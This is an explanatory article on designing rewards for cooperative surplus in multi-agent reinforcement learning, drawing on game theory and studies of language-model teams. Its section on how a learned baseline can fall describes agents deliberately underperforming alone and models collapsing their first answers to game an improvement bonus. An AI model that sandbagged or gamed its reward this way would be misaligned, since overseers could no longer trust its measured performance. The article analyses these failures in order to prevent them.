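# Rewarding cooperative surplus and synergy in multi-agent reinforcement learning

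## What cooperative surplus is and why one would reward it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Examples include robot arms lifting a bar together, programs trading in a market, and language models splitting a coding job. Such a group can often achieve more by cooperating than its members would otherwise, and the difference is the cooperative surplus. A designer who can measure this surplus can add it to the reward used to train the programs. Synergy is a broader term for any joint result that differs from the sum of its separate parts.

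### Agents, rewards and settings

An agent is a program that observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called its reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. Its return is the total reward over time, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 7.29 to the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return and uses no other information about what the designer intended.

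The usual extension to several agents is the Markov game, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. Each agent has its own policy and reward function, but the next state and all the rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of actions all the agents take at once. The other agents are part of each agent's environment, and because they are learning too, an action that once earned a high reward may earn a low one after their policies change. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026) in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, an agent may treat the others as a fixed part of the environment while their policies stay the same, but not during a training run in which all of them change together. The number of joint actions also grows quickly with the number of agents, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint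 actions.

The relationship between agents' rewards determines what kind of problem they face. In a shared-interest setting, every agent receives the same reward, so they can fail to coordinate but their interests never conflict. In a zero-sum setting, the rewards always add up to zero, so two agents cannot create a surplus by cooperating. Most situations between separate owners are mixed-motive, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Du and colleagues use football to show how a small change in rewards can turn one setting into another. A team whose players care only about winning has a shared interest. If each player also receives a bonus for each goal they score, the setting becomes mixed-motive, because a player may now shoot when a pass would serve the team better.

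*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines a problem of cooperation as one in which agents could raise their joint welfare but have trouble doing so. Such problems can arise in both shared-interest and mixed-motive settings. The best-known mixed-motive case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row agent's payoff first.

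| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other agent cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two agents that each maximize their own reward get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither agent gains by changing alone. A situation like this, where individually sensible choices leave the group worse off, is called a social dilemma.

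### From coalition values to a surplus

Cooperative game theory leaves out the individual moves and records only what each group can get. For a set of agents S, the coalition value v(S) is the payoff that S can obtain by acting together. With N for the set of all agents, the cooperative surplus is

surplus = v(N) − Σ v({i}), summed over every agent i in N.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair can get a total of 6 by cooperating. If "without cooperation" means mutual defection, each agent gets 1, and the surplus is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4.

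With three agents there is more to see. Suppose A, B and C sort parcels, and v counts parcels per minute.

| Coalition | Value v | Sum of members' solo values | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A and C | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 15 | 6 | 9 |

The surplus of the full group is 15 − (4 + 2 + 0) = 9. Agent C produces nothing alone and adds nothing to B, but it adds 2 to A and 5 to the pair of A and B. The surpluses of the three pairs add up to 6, so the remaining 3 appears only when all three agents work together. A designer who tested these agents only singly and in pairs would miss a third of the surplus.

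The surplus can be negative. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose contributions overlap, such as drones that watch the same ground, so each extra agent adds less than the one before. If two drones can each watch 10 square kilometres alone, with 4 in common, together they watch 16. The surplus is 16 − 20 = −4, although the second drone still adds 6. Under a reward with this property, called submodularity, the surplus as defined above is never positive. Cooperation may still be well worth having. If two drones that ignore each other's position would cover only 12 square kilometres, coordination gains them 4. The two calculations give different answers because they subtract different baselines, or results without cooperation.

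Cooperative surplus is synergy in payoffs, meaning that the group obtains more than the sum of its members' separate payoffs. Synergy in effects is a joint change in the world that the agents' separate actions would not produce. *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one robot hand holding a bottle while another twists off the cap. Synergy in information is a pattern in the whole group that no member shows alone. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses this sense when it treats synergy as a property of how parts relate to a whole. One kind of synergy can occur without the others. For example, two robot arms that jointly throw the bottle across the room produce a joint effect but probably no payoff.

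### Why put it in the reward

The general form is short. Agent i trains on

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + β × G,

where rᵢ is its own reward, G is some measure of the surplus and β is a weight that the designer sets. With β = 0 the agent trains on its own reward alone.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the weight β affects cooperation. Let G be the pair's total payoff minus 2, the total under mutual defection. With β = 1, each agent's reward is its own payoff plus G. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 + 4 = 7 for cooperating and 5 + 3 = 8 for defecting, so it still defects. Against a defector, it gets 0 + 3 = 3 for cooperating and 1 + 0 = 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. Cooperation becomes the better reply to both only when β exceeds 2, so a small bonus for cooperation does not reliably produce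 a small increase in cooperation.

Garrido-Merchán notes that replacing each agent's reward with the sum of both rewards makes mutual cooperation the unique equilibrium, but of a different game. That may be the right engineering decision, and the designer should then report it as a change to the problem. Alternatively, the designer can use the extra term only to aid training and still measure success by the original goal. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) does this in a shared-interest setting, where each agent trains on the common task reward plus a term of its own but success is still measured by the task reward.

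The most practical reason to add such a term is that task rewards are often sparse. Chitnis and colleagues tested agents on six simulated robot tasks that give a reward of 1 when the agents reach the goal and 0 otherwise. If each of two arms independently makes the right move by chance once in a hundred tries, both make it together once in ten thousand. Until that happens, the agents have no reward to learn from. The researchers added a bonus for joint effects that models of each arm on its own failed to predict. With this bonus, the agents learned more efficiently than with the sparse reward alone or with a standard bonus for surprising outcomes, which does not single out outcomes that need two agents.

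Teams of language models have a similar problem. The technical report on *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a model that learns to delegate subtasks to helper agents, describes a failure called serial collapse, in which the lead agent ends up doing everything itself. An agent that never delegates can't learn whether delegation helps, so the developers reward it for creating helpers, at least early in training.

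Free riding is another reason to reward surplus. A team reward gives every agent the group's full total. Du and colleagues describe the resulting "lazy agent" problem, in which some agents grow complacent because they cannot tell what they contributed. If C idles in the sorting example, the group obtains 10 and C still receives 10. A reward equal to what the group gains from C's work would give C 5 for working and 0 for idling. This reward must be computed separately for each agent, because a surplus bonus split equally would give the idler a share of what A and B earned. Free riding is worse in mixed-motive settings, where an agent may benefit from a public good while its own reward favours leaving others to provide it.

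In other cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents miss a mutual gain even though they may fully understand the situation. More exploration would not help them, because each agent's own reward favors actions that forgo the joint gain. Learning can lead to a different outcome only if agents also take some part of each other's payoff into account.

### Four choices

The designer of a surplus reward must decide which agents to count, which baseline to subtract, which formula to use and which agents to reward. A mistake in any one of these choices can spoil an otherwise sound reward.

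The surplus counts only the agents in N. Suppose the three sorters gain their 9 by pushing work onto a fourth agent, D, who is outside N and loses 12. The four agents together are 3 worse off, but the reward is still 9. Cooperation that benefits insiders at the expense of outsiders is collusion, and a surplus term that ignores outsiders will train agents to collude as readily as to work together honestly.

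The choice of baseline can change even the sign of the surplus when the payoffs stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, one might measure what an agent gets "alone" by holding the other agent fixed at some default action. If that action is defection, the solo value is 1 and the surplus is 4, as before. If it is cooperation, the solo value is 5, since the agent can exploit its partner, and the surplus is 6 − 5 − 5 = −4.

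In a less artificial case, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation of one chief executive and up to eight specialists. With eight specialists, the organisation beat a single copy of the model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 percentage points on average across all 16. But the organisation also generated far more text, and a single agent allowed to produce as much recovered about four fifths of the gain. Most of the apparent surplus in accuracy therefore came from extra computation, which a lone agent could also have used. The organisation's advantage in speed was much more solid, as it reached similar scores about three times sooner by the paper's estimated running times. The fair baseline depends on whether computation or time is scarce.

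The reward formula matters because agents will find whatever behavior it rewards. *s³* (2026), on training swarms of language models, counts a team as successful if at least one agent reaches the correct answer, and deducts up to a quarter for the text the team generated. Adding up the agents' individual successes would have rewarded teams for size alone, since five agents with the same right answer would score five times as much as one. Averaging them would have pushed each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue for its answer.

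Some formulas reward signs of cooperation rather than the gain from it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) combines task performance with a bonus for delegation and communication and a penalty for slowness. Delegation can be useful, but agents can easily delegate without any benefit. The lead agent in *Kimi K2.5* could raise its bonus by creating many helpers without dividing the work sensibly. The developers added a reward for subtasks that helpers finish, and they reduced both bonuses to zero during training so that, by the end, only the task result was rewarded.

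Methods differ in how they assign reward among agents. Zarov and colleagues give the whole organisation one collective reward without estimating any agent's contribution, and average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks still rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over training. *Kimi K2.5* avoids the question by training only the lead agent and keeping its helpers fixed. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent a weighted team reward plus a local reward. Another option is to divide the total by contribution, and the Shapley value is the standard rule for doing so. An equal split can be good enough when one developer owns every agent and wants only a training signal. When the agents have separate owners, the owners must also be willing to accept the division. If the sorters' 15 is split equally, A and B receive 10 between them, which is exactly what they can earn without C, so they gain nothing by including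 C.

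## Choosing the baseline: what the agents would achieve without cooperating

The surplus formula subtracts what each agent would obtain without cooperating. The parcel example gave those numbers in a table. In practice, a designer has to measure or compute them, and must first decide what "without cooperating" means. The other agents might be absent, present but selfish, or working on the same job without exchanging anything. The baselines from these readings can differ by more than the surplus itself.

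### Absent partners, selfish partners and equilibria

The most literal baseline is what each agent earns alone. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses it to compare pairs of people with pairs of language-model agents. Each member's gain from pairing is half the pair's joint reward, minus what that member earned alone in a separate phase. This gain was 1.44 points per trial for people and 2.44 for the agents.

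The baseline can also be a single agent that does the whole task. *CooperBench* (2026) assigns two coding agents one software feature each and compares them with a single agent that builds both. The single agent succeeded more often than the pair with every model. Success fell further as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Solo runs are a misleading baseline when being alone changes the task. Two robot arms that can only lift a bar together each score zero alone, so every lift counts as surplus, even a clumsy one. Being alone can also be an advantage, as it was for the two drones with overlapping views. Their surplus was −4 measured against their solo coverage, but 4 measured against drones that ignore each other. If both drones will be in the air anyway, the surplus of 4 is the useful figure.

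The baseline also depends on how the agents were trained. In one test in *Stronger-MAS*, an untrained single agent scored 5%. Two agents trained separately, one to use tools and one to write code, scored 11% and 14.5% on their own and 16% together. Agents trained together scored 96%, a gain of 91 points over the untrained agent and 80 over the separately trained pair. The 80-point gain is a better measure of joint training, because the 91-point gain also includes what each agent could have learned by itself.

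A selfish baseline keeps every agent in the environment and trains each one on its own reward, which means setting β to 0 in the general formula. It suits a designer who wants to know what the surplus term adds. But the baseline comes from an experiment, so it varies with the learning algorithm, the random seed and the length of training. Garrido-Merchán notes that no learning rule in which agents ignore each other's payoffs can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. If training stops too early, the selfish agents may still be playing badly, which inflates the surplus.

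When the payoffs are known, a designer can compute a non-cooperative equilibrium instead. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, with a total payoff of 2, but other games have several. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium with a total of 8, which is also the best joint result. Both choosing hare is another equilibrium, with a total of 6. The surplus is therefore 0 or 2, depending on which of these two equilibria the designer uses as the baseline.

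Learning tends to favour hare, the safer choice. Against a partner who picks at random, hare earns 3 on average and stag earns 2. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learners settle on the safer equilibrium even when another would give everyone a higher reward. Selfish training would therefore usually give a baseline of 6, which is the right number if the reward is meant to solve coordination failures. A designer who cares only about conflicts of interest should subtract 8, since the players' interests don't conflict in the stag hunt. Agents with separate owners may need another baseline, based on what each side can threaten to do if they fail to agree. That baseline belongs in the discussion of how to share gains.

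### Equal computing cost

Teams of language models raise a different problem because one agent can usually attempt the whole question, while a team makes several attempts and writes far more text. *Avalon-M1* shows how much of an apparent gain can come from that extra computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a method for such comparisons. It logs six resources: thinking tokens (the text a model writes while reasoning), total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. It then sorts baselines into four categories:

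- **A:** one answer from a single pass of the model.
- **B:** several independent answers combined without communication, for example by majority vote.
- **C:** a baseline that shares a stated limit with the team, such as a token budget.
- **D:** a curve of accuracy over a range of budgets.

No experiment can equalise all six resources, so the designer declares in advance which ones to match. A team demonstrates a gain from cooperation only if it outperforms a baseline that used at least as much of those resources. If a baseline does at least as well as the team while using no more of them, that gain is ruled out.

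Across nine published studies re-read this way, a multi-agent system had beaten a single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared against a sampled baseline. In one study, single runs averaged 0.670 across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, five-agent debate averaged 0.715, and a majority vote over five answers averaged 0.747. The five votes were the debaters' own opening answers, so the vote took less computation than the debate.

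Most of the 53 lost advantages were within statistical noise to begin with, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the sample can't show how often multi-agent gains are real. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require several linked facts. With equal thinking tokens, one agent matched or beat five team designs across three model families, unless its use of the context was sufficiently degraded.

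### The equal-budget ladder

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, turn the equal-cost comparison into three tests of increasing difficulty. They measure cost in completion tokens, meaning the text that the models write. If a group spends k tokens on a task and one agent working alone spends c₁ on average, the group's budget is

n_B = k / c₁,

the number of independent agents that the same tokens would pay for. A group that writes 24,000 tokens where a lone agent writes 3,000 has a budget of 8.

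The independent agents run the same model, and each receives the information that one member of the group holds. From a pool of their answers the researchers compute two curves. V(n) is the accuracy of a majority vote among n agents. T(n), usually called pass@n, is the probability that at least one of the n agents is right. With Y for the group's accuracy, the levels are:

- **Level 1:** Y > V(1). The group beats one agent.
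- **Level 2:** Y > V(n_B). The group beats a majority vote at the same token cost.
- **Level 3:** Y > T(n_B). The group beats pass@n at the same token cost.

A group reaches a level only if statistical tests confirm that level and every one below it.

The third level is demanding because no method of selecting among independent answers can exceed pass@n. A selection method returns one of the n answers, whether it counts votes, weighs the agents' stated confidence or asks another model to judge. It can therefore succeed only on questions where at least one agent is right, and T(n) is defined as the share of those questions. This argument does not cover methods that combine several answers into a new one.

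If each agent independently answers question x correctly with probability pₓ, all n agents fail with probability (1 − pₓ)ⁿ, so

T(n) = 1 − the average of (1 − pₓ)ⁿ over all questions.

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, and that wrong agents all give the same wrong answer. One agent scores 0.50. A majority vote of five also scores 0.50, because voting brings accuracy close to 100% on the easy questions and close to 0% on the hard ones. Pass@5 is 0.70, so a perfect judge could gain at most 20 points over the vote, by picking the lone correct answer on hard questions.

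Each extra agent adds less to pass@n than the one before, and pass@n can never exceed n times the accuracy of one agent. When agents do well alone, pass@n soon approaches 1, so cooperation can add almost nothing. A group that pools its knowledge can far exceed pass@n if its members are rarely right alone, because pass@n then stays low.

He and colleagues tested groups of four agents running a model with 27 billion parameters on HiddenBench, GPQA-Diamond and DocSweep. In HiddenBench, each decision has three options. The facts every member sees favour a wrong option, but the members' private facts together point to the right one. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that every member sees in full. DocSweep spreads each answer over more documents than one member may open.

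| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Budget n_B | Accuracy minus pass@n | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HiddenBench** | | | | |
| Blackboard | 0.369 | 8.6 | −0.331 | 2 |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.688 | 8.8 | −0.015 | 2 |
| Debate, three rounds, told that facts are split | 0.841 | 11.1 | +0.109 | 3 |
| Fact forwarding | 0.959 | 6.2 | +0.310 | 3 |
| **GPQA-Diamond** | | | | |
| Blackboard | 0.909 | 4.22 | −0.039 | 0 |
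| Debate, two rounds | 0.899 | 4.24 | −0.049 | 0 |
| **DocSweep** | | | | |
| Self-organised group | 0.200 | 4.93 | +0.026 | 2 |
| Readers plus one member who combines findings | 0.930 | 4.56 | +0.759 | 3 |

On a blackboard, agents post messages that the others can read. With fact forwarding, they pass on only their private facts, word for word. The two methods' results differ greatly on HiddenBench because an agent with partial facts tends to reach the wrong conclusion, and the others then adopt that conclusion when they needed the facts behind it. On GPQA-Diamond, the agents have no private facts to pass on. Messages may still prompt a model to reason further, but neither method reliably beat a single agent on this benchmark.

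A high level doesn't always mean a good result. The blackboard group reached level 2 with only 37% accuracy because most of the independent agents voted for the wrong option. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a starker case using a smaller model on a similar four-option task. Debate scored 0.182 and a vote scored 0.010 with nearly the same number of tokens. That is a surplus of 17 points, but debate still scored below the 0.250 expected from guessing.

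The HiddenBench surplus also depends on dividing the facts among the agents. A single agent given all the facts and an equal budget scored 0.942, so fact forwarding beats it by less than two points. If the facts belong to separate owners, or are too many for one agent to read, the comparison with partly informed agents is fair. Otherwise, it is probably better to give one agent all the facts.

Pass@n is also more a ceiling than a practical alternative, because using it requires a way to recognise the right answer. A program can do that for computer-checked proofs, so pass@n is an ordinary baseline there. For most other questions, the realistic alternative is a majority vote, and a group that scores between the vote and pass@n has created value. Level 3 tests the stronger claim that the interaction produced correct answers that no independent attempt had found.

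If the baseline accounts for token use, the tokens used for coordination count against the group. When He and colleagues let members decide who would collect the facts, the group scored 0.677 and used as many tokens as 21.3 independent agents. When they assigned that role in advance, the group scored 0.863 and used as many tokens as 11.3 agents. Assigning the role raised the group's margin over pass@n by 0.254, of which 0.187 came from higher accuracy and 0.067 from lower token use.

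The ladder leaves out the cost of reading, however. In PACE's accounting, a debate among K agents over T rounds costs as much as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent samples, if agents read only the previous round's messages and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With four agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 8 + 6 = 14 samples. Counting only written text gives 8. A designer who pays for both should match both.

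### How a learned baseline can fall

Most of these baselines are measured by observing agents act. If those agents are also the ones being trained, the measured surplus can rise because the baseline falls. Suppose A's solo rate drops from 4 parcels a minute to 1. The surplus rises from 9 to 15 − (1 + 2 + 0) = 12, although the team still sorts 15 parcels a minute.

| Case | Team output | Solo output of A, B, C | Measured surplus |
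|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 4, 2, 0 | 9 |
| Teamwork improves | 17 | 4, 2, 0 | 11 |
| A holds back when alone | 15 | 1, 2, 0 | 12 |
| Everyone idles when alone, and teamwork worsens | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 13 |

A reward equal to the surplus ranks these cases almost exactly backwards.

Whether training pushes agents that way depends on whether they are also trained on their solo runs. Policy-gradient training makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. If the designer trains only on the team runs and subtracts a solo score obtained separately, nothing A does in a team run affects that score, and A's solo actions receive no reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) relies on this to train a pair of models, one that thinks and one that solves. The thinker's credit is the joint result minus the solver's result in a fresh solo run. The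 thinker's actions cannot change the solo result, so subtracting it does not bias the thinker's training.

An agent has an incentive to perform badly alone when a solo run and a team run form one episode and the surplus is the reward. Each parcel A sorts alone then lowers its reward by one point. A can learn to idle in solo runs without understanding the scheme, because it can detect that the other agents are absent. A designer can also create the effect without training on solo runs, by keeping whichever version of the agents has the largest surplus. These are inferences from how the methods work, not observed results.

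Researchers have observed the effect in single models rewarded for improving on their own first answer. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw a box around part of an object, such as the handle of a mug. The model gave a first answer, criticised it and gave a final one. When the improvement bonus was the final answer's score minus the first answer's, first-answer scores rose for a while and then collapsed towards zero. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report the same exploit in their own code but give no figures. These cases are close to the multi-agent one because the first answer plays the role of a solo run, but they involve one agent rather than a team.

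The weights in the reward determine how strong the incentive is to lower the baseline. If an agent earns w times its first score plus α times the improvement, and training credits the first answer with everything that follows, then the first score has a net weight of w − α. When the two are equal, the agent has no incentive to improve its first answer, and when α is larger, it gains by doing badly on it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends an α above 1. Abbasloo and Cheng reran that recipe with w = 1 and α = 10, including its penalty for first answers that drift from the original model's. First-answer accuracy did not collapse, but on one of two base models it averaged 32.9%, compared with about 37% for models trained in other ways and 27.0% before training. The recipes differ in several respects, so the improvement bonus may not be the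 cause of the lower accuracy.

Adding the absolute score to a reward for improvement only partly removes the incentive to start with a wrong answer. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) rewards each agent after every exchange with the average of its improvement and its new score. An agent that goes from wrong to right receives 1, and one that was right all along receives 0.5. If training also covers the answer given before any exchange, an agent can still get a higher reward by starting wrong and then correcting itself.

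Agents may also damage one another's ability to act alone. A could keep all the difficult parcels for itself, so that B never learns to sort them. B's solo output would then fall even though B wasn't holding back. No source here documents an agent doing this to raise a surplus reward, but several show joint training leaving agents dependent on the partners or roles they trained with. In *NestRL* (2026), agents trained together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with new ones, because they had developed private signals. In *Stronger-MAS*, swapping the roles of two jointly trained agents cut success from 96% to 6%. Neither test measured how well the agents worked alone.

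*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) comes closer, although the partner is a bank of stored skills rather than another agent. The trained agent succeeded on 84.1% of tasks with its bank and 57.6% without it. A separately trained agent that had never used a bank averaged 70.6% late in training and peaked at 87.5%. The bank's effect is 26.5 points measured against the same agent without it, 13.5 points against the separately trained agent's average, and −3.4 points against that agent's peak. The test conditions differed somewhat, so the exact figures matter less than the spread.

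Joint training does not always have this effect. He and colleagues tested their smaller agents, which have 9 billion parameters, on HiddenBench. When each agent worked alone with all the facts, accuracy was almost the same before one round of group training (0.927) as after it (0.926), although the group became much better at pooling facts split among its members.

### Protecting the baseline

The simplest protection is to measure the solo scores once, before training, and keep them fixed. A would then be compared with 4 throughout training and would gain nothing by idling when measured alone. He et al. do this with a frozen pool of 32 answers per question from the untrained model. The pool takes extra work to build, and it goes out of date. If A learns to sort 6 parcels alone instead of 4, and the team's output rises by 2 as a result, a frozen baseline counts those 2 as cooperation.

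A baseline that moves with the agents has the opposite fault, because it can hide progress. He et al. trained four agents over four generations on PlanBench, a test of planning. The group's score rose from 0.613 to 0.950 and a single agent's from 0.423 to 0.773. Although training clearly succeeded, the group's lead over one of its members shrank slightly, from 0.190 to 0.177, so a reward based on that lead would have shown no progress. The lead over the original single agent grew to 0.527, which overstates what cooperation contributed. It is best to compute both leads.

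Mehrab and colleagues combined the two with a bonus that counts only improvement beyond the higher of the model's first-answer score and a stored score from an outside model. Once the first answer scores below the stored score, making it worse no longer raises the bonus, and the model still loses the direct reward for a good first answer. This stopped the collapse. For the sorters, the equivalent is to subtract the higher of A's current and original solo scores. A could still hide any new skill, but it could not gain by dropping below 4. If the stored score is very high, however, the agent may rarely earn the bonus and so learn little from it.

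Separately trained solo policies keep the baseline up to date as the agents improve, which a fixed score can't do as well. The designer trains a second copy of each agent on solo work alone and never rewards it for the surplus, so training gives it no incentive to underperform. This can nearly double the computation needed for training. The solo copies also need as much tuning as the team, because otherwise the surplus will include the difference in performance that the tuning causes. The surplus formula requires one solo copy per agent, but a method that needs the value of every possible coalition requires far more, since three agents can form 7 coalitions and ten can form 1,023.

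When an environment's rules are simple enough, the designer can compute the baseline from them, and no agent can influence it. If A's gripper can handle at most 4 parcels a minute, A's baseline is 4, however it performs in a test. A later section describes a benchmark for self-interested agents that takes this approach. This method works only in environments that someone can solve, which excludes most of those where reinforcement learning is worth using. The computed optimum may also be well above what the agents can learn to achieve, in which case the surplus will be negative for much of training.

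Whatever the baseline, a surplus that rises while team output does not is a warning sign. The change in surplus equals the change in team output minus the change in the sum of solo outputs, so the designer should log the two parts separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar divergence in a single agent trained on several added rewards. At step 1302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell, and only accuracy on held-out problems revealed this. The problem is easy to miss when both parts change. If the team sorts one more parcel and the solo total drops by three, the surplus rises by four. Output has improved, but three quarters of the reported gain is false because it comes from the lower solo total.

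A solo score can fall for reasons other than lost skill. He et al. found that later generations of their agents, when working alone, often gave answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. The program marked these answers as wrong, which lowered the majority-vote score without showing that the agents reasoned any worse. Reading a sample of solo runs would reveal this problem. To test whether an agent has lost a skill or is withholding it, a designer could briefly train a copy of the agent on solo output alone. If the score recovers within a few updates, that suggests the agent had the skill all along.

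## Writing the surplus into the reward

The simplest surplus reward subtracts the baseline from the team's total and gives every agent the result. Often this trains the same behaviour as a plain team reward. In those cases, a careful baseline makes the reported surplus more accurate but doesn't change what the agents learn.

### When a surplus reward is only a team reward

Subtracting a fixed baseline from every policy's score does not change their ranking. A policy that sorts 15 parcels beats one that sorts 13 by two parcels, whether or not the designer first subtracts 6 from both. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves more generally that an added reward preserves the ranking of policies if its expected return is the same under every policy. A baseline that varies only with the starting situation, such as a higher one for a heavier load, also preserves the ranking because the agents cannot affect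 it. It may still make training steadier, since a good result on a hard job no longer scores lower than a poor result on an easy one.

The equivalence fails when agents can influence the baseline, as the idling sorters did in their solo runs. Agents can also influence a baseline that depends on the current state. If the designer keeps subtracting what the sorters could do separately with the parcels now on the belt, the team can increase its reward by letting parcels too heavy for any single arm pile up.

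Subtracting the baseline at every step can also change the task. Suppose an episode ends when the team has sorted a batch of 30 parcels. Without discounting, the team reward is 30 at any speed. If the designer subtracts 6 per minute, a team that finishes in two minutes scores 18 and one that takes three minutes scores 12. The baseline now rewards speed, which the designer may want. But if the agents can also abandon the job, a beginner team that sorts 5 parcels a minute loses a point every minute and does best to quit at once. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the opposite error, in a task where the agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding a constant that makes the reward for each step positive causes every optimal policy to avoid the goal. A per-step constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length or never end. Otherwise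 the designer should subtract the baseline once per episode.

### Combining the gains

A surplus reward also differs from a team reward if it combines the agents' gains non-linearly. Agent i's gain is its payoff minus its baseline, gᵢ = uᵢ − dᵢ. Suppose two agents have baselines of 4 and 2 and can reach only the three outcomes in the table.

| | (12, 2) | (7, 6) | (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains g₁, g₂ | 8, 0 | 3, 4 | 5, 2 |
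| Sum of gains | **8** | 7 | 7 |
| Product of gains | 0 | **12** | 10 |
| Smallest gain | 0 | **3** | 2 |
| Smallest fraction of best attainable gain | 0 | 0.375 | **0.5** |
| Bonus of 1 if every agent gains | 0 | **1** | **1** |

The sum is again the team reward, and it ranks (12, 2) first although agent 2 gains nothing. The product, known as the Nash bargaining solution, favours (7, 6). According to Garrido-Merchán, maximising the product is the only rule that wastes no payoff, treats identical agents alike, does not depend on the units of each agent's payoff, and makes the same choice when an unchosen option is removed.

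The condition about units matters when agents' rewards come from different sources. If a change of unit makes agent 2's payoffs and baseline ten times larger, maximising the sum selects (7, 6) instead of (12, 2), and maximising the smallest gain selects (9, 4) instead of (7, 6). Maximising the product still selects (7, 6).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution compares each agent's gain with the most that agent could gain without pushing another below its baseline. Here those maximums are 8 and 4. As *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) explains, the rule aims for equal proportional gains. No outcome here gives equal fractions, so the table uses each outcome's smaller fraction, which is highest at (9, 4). This measure is also independent of units, but it depends on unchosen options. If (12, 2) became impossible, agent 1's largest possible gain would fall from 8 to 5, and (7,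 6) would score 0.6, compared with 0.5 for (9, 4).

With these non-linear formulas, even a fixed baseline affects what the agents learn. If agent 1's baseline rises from 4 to 6, (9, 4) beats (7, 6) on the product by 6 to 4, but the ranking by sum does not change. An error in the baseline that would be harmless in a team reward can therefore lead the agents to a different outcome.

Each formula also has weaknesses as a training signal:

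- **Smallest gain:** gains of 3 and 3 score the same as gains of 3 and 40. Only the worst-off agent's result affects the reward.
- **Bonus if everyone gains:** agents learn nothing from it until all of them beat their baselines, and have no reason to improve afterwards. Paying the sum only when everyone gains solves the second problem but not the first.
- **Product:** two losses multiply to a positive number. The outcome (1, −2) gives gains of −3 and −4, and so the same product as (7, 6).

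*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) handles negative products while training on several objectives at once. The method first finds a Nash equilibrium among the objectives and uses their values there as the baseline. It then maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains over this baseline, which gives the same ranking as their product when all gains are positive. To keep the logarithms defined, it replaces each gain with a smooth function that stays close to the gain when the gain is safely positive and above zero otherwise.

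The designer must also multiply whole-episode gains, because multiplying step by step gives a different answer. If agent 1 gains 2 on the first step and agent 2 gains 2 on the second, the product is 0 on each step but 4 over the episode. The best action may then depend on who has gained so far, which may not be part of the current state. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that maximising the expected product is computationally intractable even in small environments, and that policies based only on the current state can fall well short of the optimum. Its algorithm uses past rewards, and in two simulated environments it beat the best weighted sum of rewards.

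The product is easier to use as a score. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) used it to evaluate language models playing a version of the board game Diplomacy in which nations earn points by keeping fewer armies. The paper's definition subtracts a disagreement point for each player, but the experiments set all of these to 0. The score therefore measures how well the players did but doesn't compare this with what they would have got without cooperating.

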